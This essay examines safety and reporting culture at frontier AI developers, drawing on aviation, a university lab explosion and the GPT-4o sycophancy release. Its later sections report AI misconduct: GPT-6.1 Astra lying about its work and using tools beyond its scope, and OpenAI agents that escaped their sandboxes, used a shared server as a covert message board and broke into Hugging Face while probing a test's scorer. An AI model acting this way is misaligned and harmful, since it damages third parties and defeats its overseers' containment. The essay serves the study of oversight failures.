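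The law makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee who sues only has to show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company attributed the firing to "sexual discrimination against a male employee," which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, argue that almost nobody in such a position can prove retaliation. The new burden of proof would help them only if the law covers the kind of concern they raised.

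The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains how narrow that range is. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. Employees can rarely estimate the casualties of something that has never happened. Any employee may report a violation of the law, including a misleading public statement about safety. Only employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents may report a danger that breaks no law, and it is unclear how many employees that includes.

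SB 53 does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to the California Assembly. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with the $2 million Kokotajlo risked. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more than the fine. Proposals for a federal law were still before Congress in August 2026.

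The engineer with the misconfigured agent would gain almost nothing from SB 53. Her mistake probably threatened no catastrophe and broke no law.

### The European code's "healthy risk culture"

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives companies that make general-purpose AI a voluntary way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture," and the code gives seven examples of what would indicate one. In such a company, leaders set the tone, staff can challenge decisions, and people who assess risks have enough independence. Staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company acts appropriately on the reports it receives. The company also reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against anyone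 who informs the authorities.

These indicators cover much of Reason's reporting culture and some of his learning culture. They omit the central part of a just culture, because none concerns how employees are treated when they admit a mistake. The code does offer companies some reassurance of this kind. Under a recital in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company does not admit wrongdoing by reporting a serious incident.

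The Commission's AI Office gained power to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But a company is unlikely to face a fine merely for a poor staff survey, because the indicators are examples in a voluntary code.

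People who work with AI providers can also report violations of the act anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. When it opened in November 2025, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* warned that people who made such reports would not be legally protected against retaliation until August 2, 2026. The tool is for reporting violations, so, like California's law, it doesn't help the engineer.

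### What the companies promise

In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026), AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. The policy distinguishes misconduct from "AI safety concerns," such as unsafe model behavior or gaps in testing. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and give an update within 30, but it sets no deadline for safety concerns. The Compliance team and relevant experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can take the matter to senior executives or a board committee. A check like this might have helped the engineers who wanted pictures of the shuttle Columbia.

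OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, but the main text of the policy contains no promise about the reporter's own errors. Violations of AI safety policies count as misconduct only if they are intentional or illegal, which is close to the line Reason would draw. Security violations, including "improper system access," carry no such condition. OpenAI also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation, so a manager could still mark the engineer down for the mistake she reported.

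Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a narrower anonymous channel. Its *Voluntary Commitments* describes the channel as a way to report possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments. Employees can also report harmful uses of Anthropic's services through an emergency alert system and suggest safety improvements in a general forum. Anthropic posted an updated version of its policy on reporting and retaliation in March 2026. When it first published the policy, four of the six major AI companies still kept theirs private, by AIWI's count.

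A written policy also persuades employees less than what happens to their colleagues. In the fall of 2026 OpenAI fired members of its safety staff. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concluded that for now AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) took the firings as evidence against self-regulation. Twenty House Democrats then asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

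An employer may have good grounds for dismissing someone who has raised concerns, but the remaining staff cannot read the personnel file, and some will assume the person was dismissed for speaking up. British Airways dealt with this problem by telling its pilots in advance what it would punish.

### Blameless postmortems

Software engineers have their own way of discussing errors, the blameless postmortem. In 2012 John Allspaw, who then ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, described it in a blog post, "Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture," which drew on Dekker. After a failure, the engineers involved write down what they did, saw and expected, and managers promise not to punish them for it. Google's 2016 handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* recommends the practice and traces it to aviation and health care. The people writing a postmortem assume that everyone meant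 well and acted sensibly on the information they had.

In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a service where programmers store code, meant to empty a folder on a spare database server but deleted data on the live one instead. The company discovered that its regular backups had been failing and that the warning emails had never arrived. It recovered most of the data only because the engineer happened to have made a copy about six hours earlier, and it published a detailed account of the incident. In Reason's terms, the deletion was an active failure and the broken backups were a latent condition. An engineer who feared dismissal might have hidden details that helped the company understand both.

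The assumption of good intentions leaves out Reason's limit on acceptable behavior. It gives no guidance on an employee who knowingly turns off a safeguard to meet a deadline, so managers have to handle that case under another procedure, which may be less fair. Postmortems usually follow a visible failure, such as an outage or lost data, so the engineer who corrected her agent's access in time would trigger one only if she spoke up. The method is also poorly suited to executive decisions, because although a team can reconstruct a failed update within days, a decision to shorten safety testing may never produce a failure that anyone can trace back to it.

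AI developers have published postmortems of faults in their products. No public evidence shows whether they also write them for mistakes in safety research or in experiments with unreleased models.

### The five conditions at AI companies

The conditions that Reason drew from the aviation schemes give a mixed picture.

| Condition | What AI companies offer | What is missing or unknown |
|---|---|---|
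| Protection from discipline | Bans on retaliation for raising concerns | No published promise about the reporter's own honest errors |
| Confidentiality | Anonymous channels at OpenAI and Anthropic | No public evidence on how often colleagues guess who reported |
| Separation from those who punish | OpenAI's Compliance team runs the hotline but may also lead misconduct investigations | No outside body like NASA |
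| Quick, useful feedback | Deadlines for misconduct reports at OpenAI, monthly updates under SB 53 | No public record of what reports have changed |
| Ease of reporting | Several channels, some by phone or online | No public figures on how many people use them |

Of Reason's conditions for a reporting culture, AI companies have done most about confidentiality. The lack of separation between those who collect reports and those who can discipline staff would matter less if the companies had also made a specific promise about how they treat staff who report errors, as British Airways did. They may have done so internally, but outsiders cannot check.

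### Pressures to keep quiet

OpenAI's employees no longer have to fear losing their vested equity if they criticize the company, but equity can discourage reporting without any threat. An employee whose savings are mostly company shares loses money if a safety problem delays a valuable product. People who resign or are fired also usually lose shares that have not yet vested.

Frontier AI is a small profession. The chairs who drafted the European code's safety chapter assumed that its rules for the most advanced models would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Someone with a reputation for causing trouble has few other places to do the same work. The Institute for Law & AI adds that spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in AI, but SB 53, unlike the EU's whistleblower directive, does not protect family members. Anonymity is also weaker in a small group. OpenAI tells staff that it cannot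 identify an anonymous reporter from the hotline's technical data, but if only six people knew about an experiment, their manager would have only six people to suspect.

Competition and legal risk limit what AI companies can learn from each other. A company that described its mistakes openly would help its rivals avoid them and might give a regulator or a plaintiff evidence against it. Unlike American aviation, AI has no neutral body that collects employees' reports of errors from every company and publishes the lessons.

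Companies have a reasonable case for some secrecy. A description of how a model got around its safeguards could help an attacker, and the details of a company's training methods are valuable. The signatories of the "right to warn" letter accepted that staff should protect trade secrets, and the European code lets companies remove sensitive material from the safety reports they publish. OpenAI also argues that people need a lot of context to judge a safety concern, so colleagues are often the best people to discuss it with.

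Denmark's experience with its air traffic controllers also supports the companies, because confidentiality that frustrates a whistleblower can encourage someone else to admit an error. However, NASA publishes the hazards that pilots report while keeping the pilots' identities confidential. AI companies could do the same with many errors, including the engineer's, without revealing how their models work.

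They would first have to agree on what to report. The European code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise." This is close to Reason's meaning, but it gives staff no criteria for recognizing one. Air traffic controllers can measure the distance between two aircraft, and nuclear analysts have a numerical threshold for precursors. But if an AI model tries to copy itself during a test, one researcher may see a near miss and another a successful test. Under the code, companies are expected to give the authorities data on near misses only as part of a report on a related serious incident.

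SB 53 is more specific about one type of event. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, provided that it happens outside a test meant to provoke such behavior and materially increases catastrophic risk. That definition would not cover the engineer's mistake, because her agent didn't deceive anyone. Unless her company has told her that unnecessary access counts as a near miss, she may fix the mistake without realizing there was anything to report.

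## Who decides in a research organization: the Texas Tech explosion and OpenAI's GPT-4o release

An engineer who reports that her agent had too much access still depends on someone else to decide what to do about it. On an aircraft carrier at its busiest, that decision would go to whoever knew the job best. At a Texas Tech chemistry laboratory in 2010 and at OpenAI in 2025, the people whose knowledge mattered most had little influence on the decision that led to trouble. Both seemed well suited to the carrier's approach, because research organizations hire people for their knowledge and expect them to argue.

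### The explosion at Texas Tech

On January 7, 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University in Lubbock was stirring an explosive powder when it detonated. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured one eye.

The Department of Homeland Security was paying for the research, which was meant to help detect explosives that might become a security threat. Students made small amounts of new compounds and measured their properties. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, the two principal investigators (the professors in charge) had set a limit of 100 milligrams per batch but told only some of the students, assuming that senior students would tell the newer ones. None of the students the Board interviewed knew of a strict limit. They thought they should make "very small amounts," by which they meant about 200 to 300 milligrams.

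The injured student was in his fifth year but had never handled explosives before joining the project. He had no formal training in them and had prepared by reading the literature. He and a first-year student he was mentoring needed several batches for all their tests, and they worried that the batches would differ. They decided to make a single batch of about 10 grams, a hundred times the limit. They did not ask the professors, and no rule required them to. They had found that small amounts did not explode on impact when wet, and assumed that a larger amount would do the same. The senior student wore goggles while he broke up lumps in the powder, then took the goggles off and walked away. He returned to stir the powder "one more time" without putting them back on.

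Students and professors in this laboratory chose for themselves when to wear eye protection. Another student with the same preparation might well have made the same choices as the injured student. Nobody had trained him for the work, so by Reason's decision tree he was either blameless or had made a system-induced error.

### Professors, near misses and inspectors

The investigators used Reason's Swiss cheese model to analyze the accident and found weaknesses in every layer of the university's safety management. They also found that the same research groups had had two near misses about three years before the accident.

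In one incident, a student confused two units of measurement and made 30 grams of a known explosive. At a group meeting, a professor asked how much the student had made and, on learning the amount, immediately divided the material into safer portions. The student who was injured in 2010 saw this. But nobody reported the incident outside the research groups or wrote down a rule about large batches.

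In the other near miss, a reaction began to make loud bangs. A student followed another student's advice, the banging got worse, and she fled. People concluded that she should have stayed nearby to inform the emergency responders. They could also have asked why nobody had assessed the danger beforehand, and why she had turned to a fellow student instead of a professor. Some members of the groups heard about these near misses only after the 2010 explosion.

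The U.S. Chemical Safety Board compared the department to a set of "fiefdoms." Professors formally answered to the department chair but in practice ran their laboratories largely as they pleased. Some saw safety inspections as an obstacle to their research and thought that inspectors who reported violations to the chair were "building a case" against them. The chair was also in an awkward position, being responsible for safety while running a research group.

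Inspectors often reported violations in the department's 118 laboratories, but often nobody corrected them. The university's safety office could not close a laboratory and regarded itself as a consultant. It belonged to the facilities department and reported to the vice president for administration and finance, so it had no direct line to anyone who could make a professor comply.

The inspectors also had limited knowledge, so more authority would not have solved everything. The university had based its chemical safety plan on a federal standard for toxic exposure, which hardly covers explosions. The investigators acknowledged that a university's safety staff are unlikely to understand the special hazards of every laboratory. An inspector with the power to close this one might have got everyone to wear goggles without ever asking how much explosive the students were making.

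After the accident, all the universities in the program stopped working with explosives until outside specialists could review their procedures. The stoppage lasted about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten months elsewhere. The specialists recommended a limit of 500 milligrams, an amount the Navy considered enough to injure someone, but not permanently. The Texas Tech professors chose 50 milligrams for their own laboratories. They could evidently set a cautious written limit, but nobody had required one before the explosion. The university also moved the safety office under the vice president for research, who controls internal research money and therefore has some influence over professors.

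### What universities can borrow from industry

The investigators doubted that universities could simply copy the chemical industry. A refinery makes a limited number of products under well-defined conditions, whereas researchers change their experiments all the time, and two students in the same laboratory may face different hazards. An industry handbook that the investigators cite recommends checklists for routine operations but not for research and development, for which it recommends other methods, such as asking "what if?" A checklist can cover only the hazards its author knows about. But the investigators thought that researchers could adapt some industrial methods. In one academic laboratory, researchers had learned to search systematically for possible failures, as chemical companies do.

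The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014) followed several serious, sometimes fatal, accidents in university laboratories. Its main lesson from other industries was about attitudes. Medical Xpress' *New report calls for strong, positive safety culture in academic chemical labs* (2014) summarizes the council's view that universities should focus on finding and solving problems, not just on enforcing rules and blaming people who break them. *NRC Releases Safe Science Report* (2014), a blog post, quotes the claim that aviation and health care had already benefited from such a change.

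The two positions are compatible, because a university can share an airline's attitude to errors without using its procedures. But a better attitude would not have given the students at Texas Tech a safe limit for the amount of powder. The council also gave everyone, from students to university leaders, a part in safety, which leaves open who should decide when they disagree.

### The GPT-4o update

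OpenAI faced such a disagreement in April 2025, while preparing an update to GPT-4o, a model that people used through ChatGPT. The company began releasing the update on April 24 and soon found that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, some of whom relied on it for personal advice.

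OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In reinforcement learning, a model answers many prompts, several "reward signals" score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so someone who examined them separately could have missed the danger, as with the corroded reactor head and the clogged sump at Davis-Besse.

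Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests and tried the model on a small number of users. Experienced staff also talked to it at length in what the company called "vibe checks." The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the staff thought its behavior felt slightly off. None specifically identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

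OpenAI sided with the users and released the update. It later called this decision "the wrong call." In a blog post about the company's account, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trials overrule the experts.

The user trial was a particularly weak check on this problem because it measured whether users were pleased, which training had already partly rewarded. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in both, so in Reason's terms the two layers had a hole in the same place. The expert testers were a more independent barrier because they compared the model's behavior with OpenAI's written principles.

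OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions given to the model, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised several changes:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can block a launch, even if the only evidence is the judgment of testers and the user trials look good.
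- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- The tests before a launch include sycophancy.
- Volunteers sometimes try a model before its general release.
- The company announces even small updates and explains their known limitations.

OpenAI wrote this account after it knew the outcome, so hindsight may make the testers' doubts look more significant than they seemed at the time. The company did not report how often testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out well. Suppose, using invented figures, that one update in 20 has a serious hidden fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of the faulty updates and 20 percent of the sound ones. When testers are uneasy, the chance of a serious fault is then about 17 percent, more than three times the usual 5 percent, but the update is still probably sound.

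A vague doubt of this kind is a good reason to delay a launch and look for the cause, but not to cancel the launch. The testers could have spent a few more days asking the model for advice about quarrels, risky plans and other personal matters. They might then have identified the problem and given their managers more definite evidence to weigh against the trial results.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

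OpenAI made the opposite choice in 2026. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the company had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without human help, but researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not reliable enough to release safely.

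GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on deception and "scope authorization," or staying within its assigned task. It was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. It would also go ahead without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

In 2025 OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress over time, and did not normally let them block a launch. It promised to change this after the GPT-4o episode, and 17 months later deception was one of the reasons it stopped a release. This looks like a learning culture, though other things had also changed. The decision followed a summer of reports about AI systems misbehaving, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, so a bad release was easier to imagine and would have been more embarrassing. OpenAI also had a recent model to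 fall back on, since GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier the same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

The researchers also had an easier argument to make than the GPT-4o testers, because they had poor scores on alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want, and a previous model for comparison. The case shows that safety results can outweigh commercial ones at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if its experts were worried but the safety tests looked good, which is closer to the situation in 2025.

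### Checking the conditions for deference

The carrier and the air traffic control center shared five features that let authority pass safely to experts. The Texas Tech laboratory and OpenAI's 2025 launch review lacked most of them.

| Condition | Texas Tech, 2010 | OpenAI's GPT-4o review, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A recognizable trigger | None; students had to judge for themselves when to consult a professor | The launch was a clear decision point, but testers' doubts did not change who decided |
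| Known experts | The professors, if students sought them out | Experienced testers, but with no launch test for sycophancy to support them |
| Fast feedback | A dangerous batch could seem harmless until it exploded | Clear within three days, but only after the public had the model |
| Shared training | None specific to explosives, and no written limit | Testers knew the company's principles, while the user trial measured approval |
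| A way back to normal rank | None until the accident, when work stopped pending an outside review | No described procedure for pausing a launch and then resuming it |

The missing trigger did the most harm at Texas Tech. Without one, the students had to recognize for themselves that they needed help, which required some of the knowledge they lacked. The professors probably would have stopped a 10-gram batch, since one of them had acted at once on hearing about 30 grams. At OpenAI, the testers had already spoken up by the time managers made the decision, but there was no agreed rule about how much their opinion should count.

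### Whether research suits deference to experts

There is a good case that research organizations have less need for a crisis to make people listen to their experts. Rank in a laboratory already follows knowledge fairly closely, much as it does among the doctors at the Baltimore trauma center, so a junior researcher in difficulty can usually find an expert higher up. Researchers are also used to questioning one another, which lets expert concerns come up in ordinary work. At Texas Tech, a single question at a routine meeting was enough to uncover the 30 grams of explosive, without any emergency or special procedure.

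An aircraft carrier's crew can safely defer to experts only because everyone has first had the same strict training. Texas Tech gave its students as much freedom as experienced sailors have, but no common training and no written limits. A frontier AI developer that gives its researchers wide discretion could make the same mistake, however talented they are.

Expertise in building something is also different from expertise in its hazards. A chemist may be excellent at detecting explosives and careless about goggles, and an engineer who knows how to make a model more popular may not know how flattery affects a distressed user. At Texas Tech, the professors understood the chemistry and the inspectors understood general laboratory safety, but nobody was responsible for combining what they knew. If authority simply goes to the most accomplished researcher, it may go to the person with the strongest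 reasons to continue the work.

Experts may also disagree, and a research organization has no quick way to find out who is right. The people who ran OpenAI's user trials were experts in a sense, and their results contradicted the testers' impressions. If researchers disagree about whether a model would resist human control, they may wait years for an answer or get one only from an accident. Until then, managers can easily defer to whichever expert agrees with them.

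The most serious difficulty is that research often becomes dangerous without a change of pace. Making 10 grams of powder looks much like making a tenth of a gram. OpenAI considered the GPT-4o change a fairly subtle update and had not planned to announce it. If staff let experts take over only in an emergency, they may do so too late.

For these reasons, Reason's flexible culture fits research only in part. Researchers can adopt the respect for knowledge fairly easily, but the temporary handover of control will seldom happen unless someone defines the trigger in advance. At Texas Tech, the trigger could have been any batch above 100 milligrams. Similarly, the Department of Energy's explosives manual requires a contractor who wants an exemption from a mandatory safety requirement to apply in writing, and an experienced engineer reviews the request. For an AI developer, the trigger could be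 a new reward signal, or a model that scores worse on honesty than its predecessor. Such triggers will miss some unforeseen dangers, so people still need a way to raise doubts they cannot yet explain.

### A right to stop a release

One way to deal with those doubts is to give certain people a standing right to stop a release. They can use it without proving that the danger is real, and without taking over the project the way a chief might take over a flight deck. The others only have to wait while somebody investigates.

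OpenAI's published rules give its safety experts less authority than this. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that could help people make biological weapons. The company's leaders can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The framework deals with severe harm, so it would have been little help to a tester who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off.

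These arrangements may have changed. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, contains a firmer rule. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not release the model until it has reduced the risk. It must also document why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that judgment out of date. This resembles the rule that nobody may start a refinery tower with a faulty gauge, but deciding whether a risk is acceptable takes more judgment than reading a gauge, so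 it still matters a great deal who decides.

A right to stop would have drawbacks. The universities that suspended their work after the Texas Tech explosion lost months of research, most of them because of an accident elsewhere. An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers to a less careful rival. Staff could also use the right to win unrelated arguments, or become less careful because they expect somebody else to object. And the right would do little good if people were afraid to use it, as workers at Texas City were.

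Careful design would limit some of these drawbacks. An organization could let a single tester delay a launch for a few days, for instance, but require support from a safety group for a longer delay. Leaders could still overrule the group but would have to give the board their reasons in writing. In the GPT-4o case, a short delay would have done OpenAI very little harm, since the update was one of a series and the older model was still working.

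Giving staff the right to hold up a decision shifts the burden of proof to leaders, even if leaders can overrule them. If NASA's engineers had been able to hold up the decision about photographing Columbia's wing, managers would have had to show that they did not need the pictures.

OpenAI moved toward this principle on the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra broke. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is a "safety case," a full argument from evidence about the risks, though OpenAI admits that this is harder to do for AI than for aircraft or reactors.

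Unlike a right to stop a release, the proposal applies during training. The explosive at Texas Tech was never going to be a product, and it injured a researcher while he was studying it. AI models can also do damage before anyone decides whether to release them. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain made a similar point about GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as after a model reaches users.

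## Warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, two months before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the company's agents did serious damage during an internal cybersecurity test when they escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, but none of these led the company to end the test.

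Most of what the public knows comes from three documents published on August 26: a technical report by OpenAI, its accompanying post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

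### What staff saw

The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many had no internet access and were not supposed to communicate with one another, but they could download software packages from a shared server inside OpenAI's research network. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on this server asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. By May 26, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server.

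Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not said whom the team told or what it did next.

On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, gave themselves administrator control of the server. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and recognized that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

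The agents used the server so heavily that it crashed late on July 4. The next day, responders discovered the administrator-level break-in. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route to administrator access and brought up a rebuilt version. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. The responders on June 27, eight days before the break-in was discovered, had known about the board.

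### The break-in

The repair worked for about two days. Just after midnight (UTC) on July 8, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. METR found that over the next five days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

On July 9 agents broke into a customer's application on another cloud platform and later used it as a base. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, using previously unknown flaws and login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face found that they had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

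The agents were trying to pass their test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI thought the agents were mainly looking for solutions, while METR thought they were mostly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. Most agents already had a correct answer but believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

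KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19 another alert led OpenAI's responders back to ExploitGym. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on July 21, ten days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face and about eight weeks after the internal team saw the message board.

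### Where learning failed

Most of the ways in which NASA failed to learn from falling foam have a counterpart here.

| Signal | What happened next | How learning failed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave files on the server from April 20, and notes from May 12 | No recorded response for weeks | Not noticed |
| Agents cheat during training | Automated graders give them high scores | Misread as success |
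| A team sees the board and internet access in late May | Leaders handling the July outage are unaware of the board | Not reported, or not far enough |
| An alert on June 27 | On-call staff advise that the test can go on | Not acted on |
| The server crashes on July 4 | Responders repair it and tests resume | Fixed locally |
| Hugging Face announces a break-in on July 16 | OpenAI asks about its own data | Not noticed |

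Managers at NASA misread near misses as successes, but at OpenAI the training software was the first to score one as a success. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it copy the original, and the copy received a high reward. OpenAI found only after the break-in that agents had probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack.

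The July repair resembles NASA's replacement of damaged tiles. Responders closed the route the agents had used to gain administrator access, but the agents still had a shared server, tasks they could not solve and the skill to find another flaw. The repair also wiped the message board, which had been the most visible sign of the deeper problem.

Different people seem to have held different pieces of the evidence. The team in May had seen agents get onto the internet, the responders in June knew that agents were working together, and those in July knew that agents had taken control of a server. Each finding alone could pass for the odd behavior of a clever program under test. Like the faults at the Davis-Besse reactor, the findings were more serious in combination, and someone who knew all three would have had good reason to doubt that the sandboxes could contain the agents at all. OpenAI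 has not disclosed whether anyone knew all three before July 8.

These signals are easier to notice in hindsight. OpenAI runs training and tests at a very large scale, and its staff presumably see many strange results that turn out not to matter. OpenAI has not published how many alerts its responders handled that summer, so outsiders cannot tell how unusual the June 27 alert looked.

### The decision of June 27

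It is unclear whether the on-call staff would pass the substitution test, which asks whether a comparable person would probably have done the same. Tests like ExploitGym are supposed to make models attack software, so an engineer who traced suspicious scanning to one would seem to have found a harmless explanation. The staff may also have had no rule to follow. After the break-in, OpenAI acknowledged that misbehavior by agents did not always fit its existing categories of safety or security incident, and it set out to clarify who could stop a run.

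On the other hand, the responders had correctly worked out that agents were communicating through the server and using it to reach other machines. Many security engineers would treat a failure of isolation as a reason to stop, whatever its cause, because a sandbox that leaks during a hacking test could also let attacks reach systems outside it.

To apply the test properly, an investigator would need to know several things that OpenAI has not published:

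- whether the on-call staff knew about the internet access seen in May, or about the administrator access gained the day before
- whether a written rule told them when to stop a test, and whether they had the power to do so
- whom they advised, and who made the final decision
- how often similar alerts had proved harmless, and what a pause would have cost
- what other responders with the same training would have done

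The investigator would also have trouble finding comparable people, since very few engineers had ever supervised a large group of capable agents. On the available evidence, the most likely category in Reason's decision tree is a system-induced error, because OpenAI had apparently not prepared its staff for this situation. The judgment would be harsher if it turned out that a clear rule required the staff to stop the test.

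The decision to resume testing on July 7 deserves at least as much scrutiny. Managers restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server that helped contain them. Managers could reasonably have trusted a repair that blocked a known flaw, but OpenAI has not explained what evidence convinced them that the agents would not find another way out.

OpenAI's 38-page report mentions the June 27 advice in one sentence. The long table of key events at the end mostly lists the agents' actions and omits the alert. OpenAI also published passages of the agents' written reasoning, including one in which an agent expressed excitement at gaining administrator access, but published nothing comparable from its employees. It may have written a blameless postmortem that includes employees' accounts, but it has not published one.

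METR could not fill the gap because OpenAI's investigation process and remedies were outside the scope of its work, and nearly all the transcripts its team read dated from July 7 or later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, drew attention on the day of publication to what OpenAI had still not disclosed. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September by GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, Zaheed Kara credited voluntary investigations of this and similar incidents with concrete lessons but wrote that their limited scope "left important questions unanswered." For anyone interested in safety culture, the most important of these questions is how the staff reasoned. The investigators of the Columbia accident could quote managers' emails and meeting notes, and without such material nobody could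 have learned why NASA canceled the request for pictures.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI admitted in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." In its post of the same day, it accepted more responsibility by writing that they "should have," and said that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident.

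OpenAI's main technical remedy is to monitor the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. It already did this for many training runs but not for the tests involved in the break-in. It now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. The two models behind the attack were Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But it did so after studying the incident, and monitors may do worse on misbehavior that nobody has seen before.

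On June 27, the alert worked and staff understood much of what it meant, so better detection alone would not have helped. Two other changes are more relevant. OpenAI is defining which behaviors staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It also expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

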